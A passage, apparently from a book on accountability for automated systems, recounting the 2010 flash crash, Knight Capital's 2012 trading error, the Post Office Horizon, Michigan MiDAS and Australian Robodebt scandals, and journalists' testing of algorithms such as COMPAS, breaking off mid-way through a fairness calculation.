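Within days, Reuters' *Waddell is Mystery Trader in Market Plunge* identified the fund company as Waddell & Reed, from Kansas. Barclays Capital had supplied the program, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, Waddell & Reed said that its sales were about 1% of the day's E-Mini trading and that the market normally absorbed such trades easily. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, also defended the sale as genuine hedging and said it made up less than 9% of volume while the orders were going through.

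Those percentages are accurate but not very reassuring, because much of the volume was the same contracts being traded back and forth. The official report's summary gives a more useful comparison. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, net of purchases, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program accounted for about 35,000 of the sales. Without it, sales and purchases would have been roughly equal, although some of the other sellers may have been reacting to the fall in prices it helped to cause.

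In a June 2010 survey, over 80% of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash of 6 May. *The Flash Crash*, a study that cites the survey, used detailed trading records to test whether high-frequency traders caused it. The study found that they behaved that day much as they had on the three days before, and concluded that they had not caused the crash. They could still have made it worse, because their usual trading may be harmless in a calm market but harmful when prices are falling.

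Chilton (2010), a commissioner at the futures regulator, said in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". The dispute continued, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London-based trader, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large sell orders he meant to cancel.

The most likely explanation is that several programs, each doing roughly what its owner intended, interacted badly in an unsettled market. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, except that the people involved worked for competing firms that had never agreed to build anything together.

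### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The failure of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had a much clearer cause. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the error back nine years.

One of Knight's systems split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. If a customer wanted 500 shares, it might send five orders for 100. An old feature of this system, called Power Peg, included a counter that stopped the small orders once the customer had all the shares. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

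In July 2012 Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Staff began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

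At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which had no counter to stop it. It sent small orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Senior staff soon saw a huge position building up in an account for unmatched trades, but they could not quickly trace the trades because the account collected them from several sources.

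Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made things worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The trades left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. Closing these positions cost Knight over $460 million and nearly bankrupted it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reported. Within a year, Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

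### Limits that work before the order goes out

Most of the SEC's findings on Knight's losses concerned management, although the Los Angeles Times attributed the losses to a "software glitch". Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after trades were made, ran late when trading was heavy, and relied on someone remembering the limits. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with those entering it. Such a control would have exposed the fault almost at once. Staff also had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

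These gaps broke the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker to have controls that stop an order from reaching the market if it exceeds the firm's capital limits or looks like an error or a duplicate. The firm must review those controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Such limits do not depend on anyone noticing a problem in time, so they are also an obvious safeguard for AI agents that spend or trade for a business.

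Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. In the first review, however, it mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself went wrong. The chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that it complied, and he didn't notice the difference. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not look for others like it.

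Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million, accept a formal censure and hire an independent consultant to review its systems. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the rule. After the flash crash, the SEC had already worked with the exchanges on trading pauses that begin when a single share's price moves too far. Such a pause can protect other investors from a firm like Knight, but it may come too late to save the firm.

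### Why Knight had to answer

The trading records showed whose orders they were, and the rule made the broker responsible for them. The SEC therefore did not have to divide the blame among the technician who missed a server, the programmers who reused the flag, and whoever moved the counter in 2005. After the flash crash, by contrast, Waddell & Reed could point out that its program had worked as intended, and officials would not say whether they were investigating the company.

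Knight had also lost its own money, so it could hardly deny that something had gone wrong. The fine was less than 3% of what the error had cost the firm. Knight's trades moved some prices by more than 10%, so some other people got better prices and others got worse ones.

Even so, Knight did not have a second person check eight servers, though a mistake could ruin the firm. Firms seem to underestimate failures they haven't yet had, which is a good argument for rules that require precautions in advance, even where the firm would bear most of the loss.

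## Debts calculated by computers in Britain, Michigan and Australia, 1999 to 2026

Britain's Post Office, Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department all relied on software that wrongly showed that people owed them money, and all expected the accused to prove they owed nothing. Public bodies have little reason to fix such errors quickly, unlike Knight Capital, which was losing its own money.

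### How Horizon produced false shortfalls

Subpostmasters are self-employed people who run most of Britain's post offices. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology firm Fujitsu, in their branches. Horizon recorded each sale, deposit and benefit payment at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. At the end of an accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock. If the total was lower than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated nearly every unexplained shortfall as theirs to repay.

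People at the Post Office chose whom to pursue, so Horizon did not make automated decisions in the strict sense. But they accepted its figures as proof that money was missing, and Horizon could show a shortfall when none was. In October 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the same £8,000 four times. Its records then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, which produced a false shortfall of £24,000. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of around £2,000, and it doubled when she followed the instructions she was given.

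Subpostmasters who suspected a software error had few records to check it against. The terminal could print transactions only from recent weeks, and Fujitsu held the full record of data sent between the branch and the central system. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for those records but often didn't. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions into a branch's accounts from their own offices without the subpostmaster knowing, though the Post Office denied this for years.

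From 2005 subpostmasters could no longer set a disputed sum aside in the branch accounts while someone looked into it. To open for business in the next period, they had to accept Horizon's figure and either pay the difference or agree to owe it. Some signed accounts they knew were wrong because they could not afford to pay and feared losing the branch. A software fault could therefore lead an honest person to commit false accounting, which is a crime.

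### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, an English criminal court could accept a computer record only with evidence that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on reform, thought this rule impractical, and Parliament passed a law in 1999 to repeal it. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not. This saves a lot of trouble with breath tests and phone records, which are usually right and undisputed.

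In a Horizon case, Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence that could rebut the presumption. The Post Office also brought many of the prosecutions itself, so the organisation claiming the money decided what to disclose to the defence. Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon was unreliable. Her lawyers asked for records that might show it but did not get what they needed. The jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her, while she was pregnant, to 15 months in prison. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned it that the Fujitsu engineer who had testified in such cases had not told the courts about bugs he knew of, but the Post Office did not pass this on to Misra.

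Lee Castleton, who ran a Post Office branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times about unexplained shortfalls. The Post Office sued him in the civil courts, where he had to represent himself. In 2007 the High Court found that he owed about £26,000, and the legal costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

The presumption was only partly to blame for the convictions. Many defendants never challenged it, because they pleaded guilty to false accounting when the Post Office offered to drop a charge of theft. Hamilton did so to avoid prison. The Post Office's failure to disclose what it knew did at least as much damage. A rule requiring prosecutors to show that Horizon was reliable might not have helped if Post Office witnesses had simply assured courts that it worked, but prosecutors would at least have had to ask Fujitsu about the software's faults.

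In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. The difficulty is requiring proof that a complex accounting system was working properly without requiring the same proof for every text message. A workable rule might require it only when the computer record is the main evidence that a crime took place at all, as it was in most of these cases.

### From a trade magazine to a television drama

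Alan Bates lost his post office in Llandudno, Wales, in 2003 after refusing to accept Horizon's figures. He wrote to the trade magazine Computer Weekly, and in May 2009 its reporter Rebecca Thomson published the accounts of seven subpostmasters, including Bates and Castleton. The Post Office denied that anything was wrong with Horizon, and the national papers mostly ignored the story.

The article was important because it brought similar cases together. The Post Office had told many callers that nobody else was having trouble, and a subpostmaster working alone had no way to know otherwise. That year Bates and others formed a campaign group. Under pressure from MPs, the Post Office hired forensic accountants, Second Sight, whose interim report in 2013 described two software defects that had affected 76 branches. The Post Office emphasised that Second Sight had not yet found a system-wide fault.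 In 2015 a former Fujitsu employee told the BBC programme Panorama that staff could change branch accounts remotely.

More than 500 subpostmasters then sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the early version of Horizon had not been reliable, that its bugs could cause false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu could alter branch records. He compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. The Post Office had settled for £58 million just before the ruling. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that most of the money went on legal fees. The claimants received roughly £20,000 each.

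The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's and Misra's, and found that the prosecutions were an affront to justice. But fewer than 100 people had cleared their names through the courts by the end of 2023, partly because each had to bring an appeal and many wanted nothing more to do with courts.

In the first week of January 2024, more than 10 million people watched *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, an ITV drama. Within five months Parliament had passed an Act quashing convictions as a group. Journalists had published nearly all the important facts years earlier, so the drama's main effect was probably to make delay politically damaging. Some lawyers objected that Parliament was overruling the courts and would inevitably clear a few guilty people. The government accepted that risk, which was reasonable because some innocent people could have died before their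 individual appeals were decided.

### Compensation and the police investigation

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of his public inquiry's report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, he estimated that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and convicted, and found that some senior people at the Post Office knew Horizon could make errors. City AM reported that about 236 people went to prison. Williams thought there was a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. One of the dead was Martin Griffiths, whom the Post Office had falsely accused of stealing £100,000. According to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*, the inquiry heard that the Post Office paid his widow in instalments and had her sign a non-disclosure agreement. The volume covered the harm and the compensation,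 and left most questions of blame for later.

Someone whose conviction the courts or Parliament have quashed can accept £600,000 or ask for a full assessment. Others who paid false shortfalls can usually accept £75,000. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026), which covers a report by the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, gives figures for early 2026. Three schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by 31 January, and the Ministry of Justice had quashed 611 convictions under the 2024 Act. But 1,528 people had not received an offer. A fixed-sum offer took 143 days on average, against a target of 30, and a full assessment took 450 days. Another 174 people had not answered the ministry's letters about their convictions.

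Fujitsu has admitted a moral obligation to contribute to redress, which may cost £2 billion, but has paid nothing so far. Taxpayers have paid for the Post Office's conduct, and Fujitsu has kept winning public contracts.

The Act also left out people whom the Department for Work and Pensions had prosecuted, including about 100 subpostmasters in benefit fraud cases that the Post Office supported. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) criticised the department's slow review of these cases. There is evidence that Capture, an accounting program some branches used before Horizon, was also faulty, so the number of wrongful convictions may rise.

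A national police investigation is under way. Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation* reports that officers had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution and were working through eight million documents. They aimed to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, but warned that they could miss that date by up to five years unless their team of 111 nearly doubled. Paula Vennells, the Post Office's chief executive from 2012 to 2019, has lost her CBE, a state honour.

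### How Michigan's computer inferred fraud

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to run its benefits and look for fraud. Many of Michigan's false debts came from comparing wages that employers reported by quarter with wages that claimants reported by week, whereas Horizon's came from bugs in recording transactions.

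Suppose a worker earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost her job, and both she and her employer reported her earnings correctly. MiDAS could still spread that sum over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, and find that she had hidden $500 in every week she claimed benefits.

MiDAS then sent a questionnaire asking whether she had intentionally given false information. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case. Some questionnaires went to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking once they found work. Fraud requires intent, and failing to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence of intent, especially when the person may never have seen it.

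People found to have committed fraud had to repay the overpayment and pay a penalty of four times that amount, with interest at 12% a year. An alleged overpayment of $1,000 therefore became a debt of $5,000 before interest. The agency could collect by taking wages and tax refunds, and people sometimes learned of the finding only when it took their money.

Claimants took their letters to legal clinics, where lawyers noticed the pattern. In 2015 a group including the United Auto Workers union sued in federal court. Later that year the agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone. It then reviewed 22,427 of these findings and found that 93% were wrong. Newspapers often give this as MiDAS's error rate, but a larger review of 40,195 computer-only findings put it at 85%. Both figures are percentages of fraud findings, not of all claimants.

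The same review found that 44% of the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part were wrong. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, although staff may have handled different kinds of cases, but a 44% error rate in fraud findings is still a serious problem. Together, the two error rates imply about 44,000 wrong findings.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. Claimants also sought damages for harm the accusations had caused, and the state argued for years that they had sued too late or could not sue it for damages at all. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they could. The state then settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in 2024.

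### The averaging error in Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services made much the same mistake on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019 it ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits, some dating back to 2010. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The department's system divided those figures evenly among the fortnights, a method known as income averaging.

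Say a man earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year, correctly declaring no income. His employer has reported A$26,000 to the tax office. Divided by 26, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. The system compares this with the zeros he declared and finds

13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000

of apparently undeclared income. If, to simplify, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, he appears to have received A$450 too much each time, or A$5,850 in all. He owes nothing. The A$1,000 that averaging removes from each working fortnight does not help him either, since he wasn't claiming then.

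Income averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same part-time wage all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the later public inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it fails for casual workers, people between jobs, and students, whose academic year does not match Australia's tax year. These groups are the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

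The department had seldom used averaging before, and usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were regular. Under Robodebt, it asked recipients to explain the difference and used the average if they didn't. To explain it, a recipient might need payslips from a café that had closed five years earlier.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

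### What officials knew before it began

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Attorney-General's Department summarised the report for officials, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released the summary. It describes a 2014 analysis by the Department of Human Services, done before the scheme started, in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand. Some of the people whose debts were miscalculated may still have owed something, but a method that gets the amount wrong this often should not be used to demand money.

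The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had also received internal legal advice in 2014 that a debt calculated this way might not comply with the law. A senior official there strongly advised against the proposal in January 2015. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, then removed the references to averaging and to a change in the law from a draft briefing, although the plan still relied on averaging. The version that went to a Cabinet committee that March included a promise of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated".

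The Royal Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately acted to mislead Cabinet, but it could not conclude that two more junior officials had meant to do so. It also described heavy pressure to find savings and a feeling that staff should "just get it done", which helps explain why people with doubts often kept quiet. Some may have believed that the method was lawful because the department had "always" used it, without noticing how much the safeguards mattered.

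### Four years of complaints

Recipients began comparing letters online in late 2016. Guardian Australia reported many cases, and a volunteer website, #NotMyDebt, collected more. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of the year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government continued it until November 2019.

Ministers and officials publicly attacked critics. In 2017, after the writer Andie Fox described her debt in an article, the department gave a journalist details from her file. The Royal Commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister, had abused his power by using recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism.

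The usual checks also failed. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of the ruling. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme the same year, but a senior official misled the investigation.

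When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, which left little for the court to decide. A second recipient, Deanna Amato, continued with her own case. Shortly before it ended, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, then conceded that her debt was unlawful. In 2020 it decided to cancel all debts that relied on averaging and refund what people had paid.

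Felicity de Somerville's experience suggests why a refund was not enough. In 2017 the government took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. That left her unable to afford medical care for her sick daughter, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

### Two settlements

The first class action was settled for A$112 million, on top of the refunds. After legal costs, that was less than A$270 each for about 394,000 people. The judge who approved the settlement in June 2021 called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration". But he saw little evidence that officials had known it was unlawful, and said a blunder is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

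The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In 2024 two recipients applied to appeal against the approval of the first settlement, arguing that this evidence showed it was unfair. The government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million, again without admitting liability.

Not all of that goes to the people harmed. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets aside up to A$60 million for running the scheme and A$13.5 million for legal costs. That leaves A$475 million in compensation, from which the claimants' side proposed to pay A$71.25 million to the company that financed the case. Most people who choose a fixed payment could expect between A$350 and A$1,750. Those who can prove greater harm may ask for an individual assessment, with payments capped at A$20,000 for distress linked to financial loss and A$50,000 for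 personal injury, including psychiatric illness.

The court approved the settlement on 23 June 2026. Lucinda Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered and that the affair had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments after individual assessment should begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the government stopped using averaging alone.

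### Did any official answer for it?

The Royal Commission named ministers as well as officials. It found that Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled. It wrote that Christian Porter, a later minister, "could not rationally have been satisfied of the legality of the scheme", a passage read out in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. It criticised another minister, Stuart Robert, for factual claims about the debts' accuracy that went well beyond defending government policy.

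In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred Morrison and five senior officials to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which declined in June 2024 to investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* quotes the commission's explanation that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not punish anyone or compensate victims. The anti-corruption commission reversed its decision after its inspector found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest over the referrals.

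The National Anti-Corruption Commission opened its investigation in April 2025 and reported in March 2026. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, in his case partly because it considered that departments had failed to advise him properly. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the finding as a rejection of the Royal Commission's account.

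The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It thought the evidence too weak for a criminal court, which could not use key admissions they had made during the investigation. Forcing witnesses to answer questions helps an inquiry find out what happened, but it can make a later prosecution harder. That may be fair if the public mainly wants an explanation. De Somerville called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising".

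The law has changed even more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, including a clear way to seek review. It also recommended a body to audit the systems. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, reports that in November 2026 the government had still not said when it would publish a draft framework. An independent MP's bill was before Parliament, and a narrower duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies was due to begin in December.

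### Why some errors lasted longer than others

In Britain and Australia, insiders had evidence of the problem well before the public did. Australian officials had their test results before the scheme began, and staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew of Horizon's bugs while the prosecutions continued. Outsiders had to discover the problem from individual cases: subpostmasters and a trade magazine in Britain, legal clinics and a union in Michigan, and benefit recipients and a newspaper in Australia. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, too, parents spent years disputing demands for money that officials should never have made.

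Michigan stopped making fraud findings by computer alone after about two years, and Australia stopped using averaging as the sole proof of debts after about four. The Post Office was still defending Horizon 20 years after the first installations. Part of the reason is that the Michigan lawsuit challenged the system itself, while British courts spent years hearing shortfall cases one at a time, and each defendant looked like an isolated case. Averaging was also easier to challenge because it is a single rule, which a lawyer can attack in a paragraph. Horizon had many different bugs, and a subpostmaster could not tell which, if any, had caused a particular loss.

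No official in the three cases had gone to prison by mid-2026. Prosecutors must, rightly, prove what each manager knew and intended, which is difficult when so many people shared the work. The Post Office had to meet the same standard of proof when it prosecuted subpostmasters, but courts too often accepted a figure from Horizon instead of such proof.

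## Journalists start testing algorithms, 2012 to 2026

The reporters who exposed Horizon and Robodebt mainly collected complaints, until neither the Post Office nor the Australian government could treat each one as an exception. That method works only when people know something has gone wrong. A shopper who sees a higher price than her neighbour, or a defendant who stays in jail because of a score nobody showed him, may never suspect anything is wrong. From about 2012, a few newsrooms began testing such systems themselves.

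In *The Algorithms Beat*, a guide for reporters, Nicholas Diakopoulos traces the term "algorithmic accountability" to his August 2013 article in Slate. Algorithmic accountability reporting investigates how a decision system works and whom it affects. He sees it as the press's old watchdog role, applied to the people who design, own and run software that has power over others. He advises reporters to establish what a system does to people before trying to explain how it works, because courts or regulators with more access can take up the explanation later.

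### Ways of testing a system from outside

Reporters can test a system that is open to the public by changing what goes in and comparing what comes out. The Wall Street Journal did this in 2012 to find out whether online shops charged different people different prices. Its reporters rented servers that made their computers appear to be in other places, and built profiles of invented shoppers. According to *Algorithmic Accountability*, an earlier report by Diakopoulos (Columbia Journalism Review, 2014), they found that Staples, Home Depot and others varied their prices according to things such as location and browsing history. At Staples, the shopper's distance from a rival's store accounted for about 90% of the pattern.

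Such tests can mislead. A shop may be running experiments that vary its prices at random, and it may change its software between tests. A reporter at The Daily Beast wanted to know which words, such as "abortion", an iPhone would not correct when they were misspelled. He first queried the phone's software directly, but then noticed that real phones corrected some of the words he had listed as uncorrected. He had to start again with simulated phones and simulated human typing.

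Even a sound test may not show what caused a disparity. Diakopoulos and a colleague sampled waiting times for Uber cars across Washington, DC, and found longer waits in neighbourhoods with more people of colour, after allowing for income, poverty and population density. The cause could have been Uber's pricing software, drivers avoiding those neighbourhoods, or both.

When each person gets a different result, reporters can ask the public to donate theirs. During the 2012 American election, the news organisation ProPublica collected thousands of emails that the Obama campaign had sent to supporters in slightly different versions. It surveyed the people who forwarded them and concluded that, in one case, the campaign was choosing versions by age. After the election, the reporters learned that the campaign had used donation history, which varied with age. In Germany in 2018, the OpenSCHUFA project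 asked people to donate their credit records from Schufa, the country's main credit agency, and data teams from Der Spiegel and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed them. Because donating is voluntary, people with a grievance are probably overrepresented in such projects.

Reporters can sometimes get a government's data under freedom of information laws. News organisations in New York obtained the scores that the city's education department had calculated for its teachers. Analysis showed that a teacher's scores with different classes had a correlation of only 24%, so a teacher could look good with one class and poor with another. But American agencies can withhold a vendor's trade secrets, and they don't have to create new documents. *Accountability in Algorithmic Decision Making* proposes a law that would require agencies to run test cases submitted by the public through their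 systems and return the results. A reporter could then submit two files that differed only in race. This seems better than demanding source code, which few people can read and which may not reveal much without the data.

A program's code is the best evidence of whether it follows the policy it is supposed to carry out. Reporters seldom get the code unless someone leaks it or the organization using the program hands it over, as Rotterdam did with its welfare fraud model.

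Testing can also carry legal risks. Many companies' terms of use forbid it, and Columbia Journalism Review warned reporters about the American law against computer misuse. A court had sentenced Andrew Auernheimer, who was not a journalist, to 41 months in prison after he collected customer data that AT&T had left exposed on a public website. An appeals court overturned his conviction in 2014.

### ProPublica and the Florida risk scores

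The best-known investigation of this kind is ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016. It examined COMPAS, a system that Northpointe sold to American courts, jails and probation services to predict whether a person would commit another crime. Northpointe based its scores on 137 questions, which defendants answered or staff filled in from criminal records. The questions did not cover race, but they did cover whether a parent had been to prison and how many of the defendant's friends took illegal drugs.

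The article opens with two arrests near Fort Lauderdale, Florida. Brisha Borden, who was 18 and black, and a friend had picked up a child's unlocked bicycle, then dropped it when the child's mother ran after them. Vernon Prater, who was 41 and white, had shoplifted $86.35 worth of tools and had already served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving an eight-year sentence for stealing electronics from a warehouse. The analysis behind the article is much stronger evidence than this pair, which proves little because anyone with thousands of cases to choose from can find one like it.

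ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how the reporters tested the scores. They used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had scored in 2013 and 2014 from the county sheriff. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly used COMPAS to help decide whom to release. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400 matches, 3.75% were wrong.

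The reporters counted someone as reoffending if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and missed court dates. Northpointe wrote in its guide that the score predicted new offences over the same period. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, and the reporters treated scores above 4 as higher risk. The table gives their results for black and white defendants, including some figures calculated from the counts they published.

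| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share rated higher risk | 59% | 35% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share arrested again | 63% | 59% |
| Of those not arrested again, share rated higher risk (false positives) | 45% | 23% |
| Of those arrested again, share rated low risk (false negatives) | 28% | 48% |

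A black defendant who was not arrested again was thus almost twice as likely as a white one to have had a higher-risk score. The reporters also compared people with the same age, sex, criminal history and record of later arrests, and found black defendants 45% more likely to get a score above low. This comparison left out facts such as education and employment, which Northpointe said its formula used, so it can't show whether those explained the difference.

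COMPAS was not very accurate for people of any race. Of those it rated higher risk, 61% were arrested again, and only 20% of those it marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. High scores were less reliable for women. Of the women with high scores, 47.5% reoffended, compared with 61.2% of the men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it. The county was responsible for this mistake and could easily have corrected it.

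### What judges did with the scores

COMPAS is decision support, so its errors matter only if they affect what judges do. In Wisconsin, prosecutors and the defence agreed that Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, should spend a year in the county jail. The judge called his COMPAS assessment "about as bad as it could be" and gave him two years in state prison. Zilly appealed, and Tim Brennan, who had helped create COMPAS, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge then cut the term by six months, to 18 months, which he said was probably what he would have given without COMPAS.

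Another Wisconsin defendant, Eric Loomis, challenged the use of a secret formula in his sentencing, and the state's Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. The court said judges could consider a COMPAS score but could not let it determine a sentence, and it required written warnings about the score's limits. But a judge can honestly say he considered other factors whether or not the score changed his mind. Zilly's judge was unusual in saying how much difference the score had made.

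### Why both sides could be right

Northpointe answered with a 37-page paper. Its *Response to ProPublica*, published under the company's later name, equivant, "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company argued that a score meant about the same thing whatever a defendant's race. Among people rated higher risk, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white ones reoffended, so a judge had no reason to discount the rating for either group. The company said that an unbiased score should be expected to produce unequal errors when one group reoffends more often. An academic rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, also concluded that the reporters had used faulty statistics and had not shown COMPAS to be biased.

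The reporters stood by their findings. ProPublica accepted that it was to be expected that more black defendants would be rated higher risk, but thought this missed the point. COMPAS had rated 59% of black defendants higher risk when 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. Of the 1,795 black defendants who were not arrested again, 805 (45%) had been rated higher risk. The statistician Andrew Gelman told the reporters that a score could look unbiased to the person passing sentence and biased to the defendant. Northpointe also accused the reporters of ignoring the different reoffending rates. They replied in ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* that they had taken these into account, and the 45% figure does allow for them because it covers only defendants who were not arrested again.

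Both sides had calculated correctly from the same table. They disagreed about which question to ask, and a short piece of algebra shows that the answers to the two questions usually can't both be equal. The rates are linked by

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Northpointe wanted it to be equal across races. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders the score fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. The reporters' main complaint was that this rate was unequal.

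Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60% of those the score labels high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and 40% of those who reoffend had been labeled low risk (an FNR of 0.4). Half of the first group reoffends, but only 30% of the second.

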